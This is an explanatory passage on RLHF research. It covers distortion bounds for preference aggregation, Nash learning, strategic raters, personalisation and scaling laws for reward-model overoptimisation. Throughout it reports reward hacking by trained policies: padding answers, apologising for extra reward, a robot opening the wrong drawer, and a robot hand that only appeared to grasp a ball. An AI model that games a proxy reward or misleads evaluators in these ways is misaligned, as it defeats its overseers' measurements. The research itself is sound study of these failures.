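The impossibility result shows that some loss is unavoidable, but it doesn't give the size of the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) derived bounds on it in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. An alignment method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

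Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. If two answers differ in utility by d, the user picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s × d)), where s (β in their notation) measures how sharply choices follow utility. Someone who picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time has s = log 99, or about 4.6.

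If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about s/2 when s is large, and 2.34 when s is 4.6. The reason is that a vote registers weak preferences more efficiently than strong ones. Suppose 18.7% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At s = 4.6, the minority picks A over any other answer 99% of the time. The majority picks A 38.7% of the time, because it has so little at stake. Altogether A wins half its contests, and so does every other answer. A is worth 0.187 to the average user and the others 0.081, but nothing in the votes distinguishes them, and with enough answers in the pool a method that has to guess will almost always miss A.

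Standard reward modelling can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues put its distortion between about s and about s²/4 for large s. At s = 4.6, the upper bound is 5.5. The bounds also apply to some chatbot leaderboards, because they use the same fitting method.

### Nash learning

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one raters would prefer, instead of scoring each answer separately. The developer then looks for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time. Such a policy is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player submits a policy and the preference model determines the winner.

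Nash learning would choose A from the three options in the earlier table, because A beats both rivals. It can also handle cycles in preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no score can fit this pattern, because X would have to score log 2 above Y, Y log 2 above Z, and Z log 2 above X. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

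Dong and colleagues also found that a more capable reward model doesn't solve the problem. A richer internal representation improves the fit by distinguishing answers that a cruder one treats as the same, but it also exposes more preference cycles that a single score cannot reproduce. On two datasets of human ratings (jokes and sushi) and one dataset of chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size.

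A KL limit widens the gap between the two methods. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within the limit. Under standard reward modelling, distortion can grow exponentially with s, and distortion may be unbounded if the developer samples the two answers in each pair in a correlated way.

This may seem odd, since a KL limit is supposed to make optimisation safer. Gölz and colleagues explain it with an example, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Let s be 4.6, and suppose that 95% of users value answer A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 5% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. The average value is 0.21 for A and 0.05 for B. Suppose also that C makes up 98% of the answers in the comparison data, so A and B are nearly always compared with C. Both usually lose, but B wins 5.9% of the time, because the 5% who value it nearly always choose it, while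 A wins only 5.1%. B therefore gets a higher score than A, even though 70% of users would choose A over B.

This wouldn't matter without a KL limit, because C has the highest score and is also the best answer. But suppose the reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time, and never C. A limit of 0.69 nats lets the policy move entirely to A or entirely to B, but not to C. This keeps the policy near the reference, where the score is wrong. Standard reward modelling then moves it to B, and average utility falls from 0.13 to 0.05.

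The example depends on the compared answers being very different from those the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two match, which is closer to what careful developers try to arrange. These results are also worst cases and don't show what a typical population would lose.

Nash learning removes one source of error from the aggregate, but it has other limits. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because it follows the majority when there are only two options. Its guarantee weakens as choices follow utility more strictly, and it assumes that the developer knows the true win rates. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that in practice Nash learning optimises against a fixed, learned preference model, and a policy can still exploit such a model by finding answers that it misjudges.

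### Guarantees for groups

A good average can hide a group that does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that many chatbots have some information about their users. If half of users want only answer X and half want only answer Y, any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of 0.5. A policy conditioned on each user's group can give every user a utility of 1.

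The GLHF algorithm learns a policy that depends on a user's group memberships, from one comparison per user. With enough comparisons, it achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group on a list at once. If the groups are separate, this is simple, because the developer can run Nash learning on each. It is harder when they overlap, since a woman over 60 who works from home belongs to three groups but receives one answer. Treating every combination of K groups as its own group could create 2^K separate problems, each with very little data. GLHF instead keeps one candidate policy per group and mixes those that apply to the user.

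Brodkey and colleagues compared GLHF with Nash learning on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate comparisons for training and to measure utility afterwards. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left the worst-off group further from its optimum than no learning, even though it raised average utility for the population. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

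Neither test involved training a language model, and choosing among four or six options is very different from writing free text. The team also chose the coffee groups by judgement, based partly on ratings it had set aside for the purpose. GLHF has a more basic limitation, because it requires data on users' groups both in training and in use. For the Pell Grant, the company would have to know which students have low incomes.

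### Raters who know the rule

The examples so far assume honest raters, but the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. In the three-option table, 60% of raters want A, but B wins because nearly everyone ranks it above C. A's supporters can help A by claiming to prefer C when they compare B with C. If slightly more than one in six of them do this, B's Borda count drops below 0.60 and A comes first. Here the lie raises average utility from 2.8 to 6, but raters who care very little or who want something harmful can use the same tactic.

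Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic rater can make the policy produced by one existing method for combining diverse preferences almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

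One possible response is to require a method to be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. For 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic theorem that if no voter can gain by misreporting, the voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options.

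One compromise is to estimate each rater's reward function separately, take the median for each feature, and optimise a low estimate of the result. Using the median instead of the average means that a rater who exaggerates can barely move the result. The method is approximately strategyproof, and the policy it produces approaches the best one as the number of raters and comparisons grows. But it assumes that reward is a linear function of known features and that a policy can achieve any combination of feature values within a certain range. Language models probably don't satisfy the second assumption, since features such as length and detail tend to go together.

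*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A contractor who judges a few hundred summaries has little reason to learn the rule and little influence if they do. Users who care how a chatbot talks about their politics, and can organise, have more reason to learn it and more influence.

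### One score per person

If combining ratings causes these problems, a developer could stop combining them, as Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the pooled ratings will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. To personalise a model, a developer can add a small set of weights for each user, learn a reward with a shared part and a personal part, or put a description of the user's preferences in the prompt.

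Personalisation has drawbacks, which Gârbacea takes seriously. Storing and running millions of variants is expensive, although one system already serves thousands of sets of personal weights from a single graphics processor. Auditors would find it harder to hold a developer to a standard if every user had a different model. A model with information about a person's beliefs and weak points is also better able to manipulate them, and one that always gives people what they currently like may keep them from changing their minds. Personalisation also reduces privacy, since a chatbot must learn or infer a family's income to answer correctly about the Pell Grant.

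Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, format and technical level can vary freely with the user. Personalization on value-laden topics needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and protection against harm to others stay the same for everybody. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, which brings aggregation back for the questions people disagree about most.

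Personalising reward models assumes that people have settled preferences to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many rater responses reflect no real preference, particularly on complex and value-laden questions, and that developers should check for this before they aggregate or personalise. Two raters who disagree may hold different values, or may both have been guessing. A personal reward model fitted to guesses would be worse than a pooled one, which averages out some of the noise.

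Gârbacea also suggests that pooled scores are especially easy to hack, because averaging inconsistent judgements creates spurious patterns that a model can exploit. This is plausible, but the paper offers no experiment to support it. Personal scores may be easy to hack too, because each is based on far fewer comparisons and so is likely to contain larger errors about answers the user has never seen. If the user tends to reward flattery, there are also no other raters to offset it.

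## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

Gans used three responses with invented numbers to show how a flawed score can first help and then hurt. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this pattern with human raters in 2020. They trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, quality fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until the predictions were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. Optimising ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, also helped at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

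Drawing such a curve accurately takes many human judgements because neighbouring points differ only slightly. The most influential measurements therefore use no human raters.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and checked the gold score along the way. They scaled the gold score so that the reference policy averaged zero and the standard deviation was 1.

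One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

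For a single prompt, the proxy reward never falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample always contains an answer at least as good by the proxy's standard. The gold reward rises and falls irregularly, and its curve is smooth only when the scores are averaged over many prompts.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the averages with two formulas, where R is the gain in gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

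best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

They fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. (This β has nothing to do with the price of a nat in the KL penalty.)

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

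d = α / 2β

and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance.

Some made-up coefficients show how the curves behave. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1 standard deviation. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) = exp(2) ≈ 7.39, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.11 standard deviations.

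| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 1.04 |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, but getting there would take 200 billion answers, so in practice the sampling required limits the damage. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Its curve is flat near the top, so continuing to 100 nats would lose only about 6% of the peak gain, but a training run can keep going until the whole gain is gone, which happens at about 400 nats with these coefficients.

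Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, so the larger gain per nat for best-of-n in the table doesn't show that it is the better optimiser. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, such as its choice of synonyms, and such changes seem to account for many of the nats in reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

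Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. Their reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. They kept it because the obvious fix, replacing log d with log(1 + d), extrapolated substantially worse.

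### What moves the peak

Optimising against larger reward models gave better true quality. As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell. A smaller β means that true quality reaches a higher peak, and does so after more optimisation.

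More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Beyond that they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons helped little. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss down to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

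Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. It is mildly reassuring that the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy, but only two sizes were compared, and both are tiny by today's standards.

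Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a shorter KL distance but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so stopping the run early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### The predicted value of fresh labels

A developer can also stop every so often, collect new ratings of the current policy's outputs, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate what this is worth. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

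R = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round would give. With the coefficients used above and d = 7.39, four rounds would add 0.15 × 7.39 × log 4, or about 1.5, and raise the gain from 1.1 to 2.6.

The predicted gain from three extra rounds of labelling seems too large. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, even though each new reward model has to score outputs from a better policy, which may be harder to tell apart. It also assumes that the distances add up, so that no round undoes the work of another, and it applies the formula at small distances, where it is least reliable. With enough rounds the formula predicts an unlimited gain, which is plainly wrong. Gao and colleagues, who did not run the experiment, say that it must break down below some minimum distance. The formula gives a reason to expect fresh labels to help, with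 diminishing returns as k grows, but the size of the gain is guesswork.

Fresh labels would also leave alone whatever limits α. If raters are simply noisy, a new round of noisy ratings has the same problem.

### Why the curve turns

A fitted curve describes the fall without explaining it. The explanation is easiest to see for the ideal policy from earlier, which weights each output's reference probability by exp(k × proxy reward). As k increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to

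the covariance of true reward and proxy reward among the policy's current outputs

Quality rises as long as higher-scoring outputs are better on average. It peaks when they are no better than lower-scoring ones, and falls once they are worse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this condition to locate the peak for a softened version of best-of-n.

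In Gans's example, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.88 under the reference policy to zero at the peak of true quality. By then, optimisation has removed most of the bad responses that had correctly received low scores. Held-out comparisons cannot show where this peak will occur, because they measure the relationship between score and quality only among the reference policy's outputs.

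True quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is wrong by the same amount for every output, it ranks them all correctly and optimising it does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns, in which quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls throughout, or falls and then rises.

True quality under best-of-n can change direction more than once, although according to their theorem it cannot, whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose that an output is good if its proxy reward is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of getting a good output is 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy reward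 increases. That may well be typical of averages over many prompts, but a developer who sees quality fall cannot be certain that it will keep falling, or that the first peak was the highest.

Even rare errors can cause trouble. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 model-written responses to a single prompt and made the proxy perfect except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. Plain best-of-n lost enough true reward that, from about 50 draws onwards, a well-tuned softened version gave about 10% more.

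### The same pattern in other kinds of training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They also tested two relatives of DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven settings of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

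All three methods showed the familiar pattern of true quality rising and then falling. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest overoptimised less, and hardly at all with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The rise and fall in true quality is therefore much better established than its exact formula.

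Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens even without a reward model to exploit because the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which a rater preferred the first response to the second and another in which a rater preferred the second to the first. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy makes the first two equally likely. The trained policy can do this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving each the same tiny probability and putting the rest on the third response, which no rater has seen. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

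For DPO and SLiC, there was little or no relationship between how well a trained model predicted preferences and how good its summaries were, so the loss did not help to detect the problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a more recent case that also has no learned reward model in the usual sense. The reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2%. The proxy score then rose to 72% while the gold score fell to about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points within 600 steps.

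### How much gain a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. A developer would like one, because it would help in deciding how many ratings to buy and how far to optimise against them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

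√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

They derive this from a simple model. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is a suitable answer to the prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their rewards, so its average reward is μ. They ask how far above μ another policy's average reward can get.

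The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the reference policy the rewards are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. That gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

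gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

At 10 nats the limit is 4.5 standard deviations. Taking the best of 60,000 draws from a normal distribution also moves about 10 nats and gives an average of 4.3 standard deviations, so best-of-n has little room for improvement even with a perfect reward model.

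The square-root bound is older and more general than the rest of the result. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that it holds for any policy and any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. A better training algorithm therefore cannot exceed the bound. Heavier tails can allow larger gains, but they create a separate risk when the heavy tail is in the error.

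The limit from the data uses a similar trick. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed Z, the advantage over μ of the best response that is both suitable and in the data (or zero, if there is none above μ), averaged over possible datasets. There are at most 2pM such responses on average. Since exp(tZ) is no more than 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over them, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

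gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best t gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The argument doesn't depend on the labels being accurate, so it covers noisy ratings as well as perfect ones. A developer can get close to the upper bound by comparing every pair among 774 responses, which takes just under 300,000 comparisons and, if the labels are accurate, ranks all 774. Picking the highest-ranked suitable response then comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large.

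Collecting more data improves quality slowly. The square root of log 3,000 is 2.83 and the square root of log 300,000 is 3.55, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises the leading term by a factor of about 1.25. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add only 17%. Doubling the term from its value at 3,000 comparisons would take 3,000⁴, or 81 trillion, comparisons.

The result also suggests setting K close to log(pM), since a smaller budget leaves some of the data unused and a larger one brings no further gain. But this depends on p, which developers can't look up. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit corresponds to 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Developers can therefore use the rule to decide how much to increase the budget as the dataset grows, but not to choose the budget itself.

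### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, generated 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as n increased.

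They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of four different functions of M to the peaks of ten models. These are the shares of the variation that each explained:

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |

The noisy labels disagreed with the noiseless ones in about a third of cases. Results were similar when the team replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the ideal KL-penalised policy.

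This rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It does not clearly distinguish √log M from log M, at least for the smallest proxy, because each is almost a linear function of the other over this range. √log M fits the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Because the fit includes a constant, the measured gain need not grow by the same factor of 1.25 as the leading term.

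The experiment is a weaker test of the theory than the fits suggest, for two reasons. First, the gold scores were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts the team examined. Second, each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The law may therefore describe the benefit of a wider range of prompts as much as that of more comparisons, and a developer who collects extra ratings on the same prompts could see a different benefit.

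The theory also does not explain the fall itself. In the model, the proxy that nearly reaches the limit is each response's expected gold reward given the data. Optimising this proxy can never reduce the average gold reward, however large the budget, so the curve flattens and stays flat. A real reward model estimates gold reward less reliably, and it may give a high score to a response unlike any in its training data.

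What happens then depends on how bad unfamiliar outputs are. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response outside the data is, on average, as good as one from the reference policy. In a related model, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume instead that most outcomes a highly capable agent could bring about are far worse than the present state of affairs. In that model, maximising a reward that contains too little information about what people want ends in disaster. They show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results. Which assumption fits a language model better depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n chooses among mostly sensible texts, but reinforcement learning can reach texts that the reference policy would almost never write, and most possible texts are gibberish.

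### What a gold reward model can prove

Nearly all of the precise results above treat another model's score as the truth. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-10 found the usual answer, a sponge, while best-of-30,000 chose a pothole. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so the experiment counted the pothole as an improvement, though it is a worse answer by any human standard.

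One riddle is weak evidence, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Their experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, not the gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which raters rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it only appeared to do so. If the gold model is the standard, an error it shares with human raters counts as a success.

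These curves may be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues used gold and proxy models from the GPT-3 family, and they note that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. Where both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold curve keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. True quality would then peak earlier, and at a lower level, than the gold curve shows.

Labels from a model can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared optimisation against human ratings with optimisation against ratings from language models. With about 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, best-of-n and repeated training on the best outputs. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the ratings and judged the results, win rates did not fall. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than reinforcement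 learning in that setup, but people did not agree.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did, but its ratings were more consistent. A GPT-4 rating differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 ratings only 10% of the time, while the equivalent figure for humans was 35%. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human ratings produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. When they used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the fall in true quality reappeared.

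Inconsistency cannot fully explain the fall in quality, since the gold reward fell even though Gao and colleagues' gold model was always consistent. But many of their proxies were very small, and the fall was worst for the smallest. A developer who tests a good-sized reward model against a single consistent judge could see quality rise throughout the test, and so greatly overestimate how hard it is safe to optimise.

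## Errors of the reward model and ways to correct them

Some outputs, such as those with padding or needless apologies, score well even though the people whose ratings trained the reward model would immediately reject them. These errors should be the easiest to correct, because the raters still judge such outputs more accurately than the reward model does. They lose that advantage when outputs mislead them too.

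### How answer length became an exploit

Early RLHF models tended to write longer answers after training, and researchers mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

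Raters in WebGPT favoured length only slightly, preferring the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model that learned only this tendency through Bradley–Terry fitting would score the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, higher. Singhal and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04, at which the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a longer answer over a shorter one by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

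The real reward model learned more than this, but not much more. It picked the preferred WebGPT answer 61.5% of the time, and its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that it had low confidence on most of the comparisons it trained on. The longer answer had won in most of the comparisons it learned with confidence, and the shorter answer had won in most of those it got confidently wrong. The raters' other preferences seem to have been harder to learn than length.

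To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

| Dataset | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
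|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before training. Language models simulated the raters and may have favoured long answers. Such a preference cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT model before training won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to write more. Training on length therefore improved the answers somewhat, but the reward model added almost no further improvement.

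Wang and colleagues describe a similar bias in models that score reasoning step by step rather than scoring whole answers. These models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

### Apologies and wrong drawers

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising for the extra reward, until the training run collapsed. Huang and colleagues don't say where the preference came from. Apologies often accompany corrections and careful refusals, so the highly rated responses may have happened to contain more of them. Apologies also require less text than padding, since a few words at the start of any answer are enough.

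The same failure occurs in robots. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has followed its instruction. Robometer often gave high scores for opening the upper drawer instead.

| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
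|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. On a physical arm, training against Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24%, compared with 10% for policies trained on the simulator's record.

A developer could easily miss this. The success rate went up, and Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test, in which a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that got nowhere, and these are easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures, and against those a success scored higher just 54% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

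0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the ideal KL-penalised policy. When optimisation is weak, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the policy's overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts, but this didn't help because both were replacing attempts that scored far lower.

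Developers can therefore check for this problem before training by labelling a few hundred of the initial policy's attempts, scoring them, and seeing whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three layouts. Training then raised wrong-block failures from 20% to 69% in that layout and eliminated them in the other two.

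A chatbot developer who suspects that the reward model scores apologetic answers too highly can compare their average score with that of other answers. But this check won't find a pattern that nobody has thought to label.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy tests count every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that training doesn't work this way. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, using a simplified policy with a single prompt. In the simplest case, each output has its own adjustable weight, and the weight grows at a rate of

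probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the policy's average proxy reward)

Some errors are harmless according to this formula. An output that scores below the average becomes less likely, so it usually doesn't matter whether the reward model scores a poor answer at −0.5 or −0.9. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect, because the formula multiplies the whole expression by that output's small probability.

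This is consistent with Gans's example, where a response that began with a probability of 2% eventually took over, because the theorem of Shang and colleagues covers only a fixed amount of training. The maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that amount grows, so errors on rare outputs can become harmful if training continues long enough.

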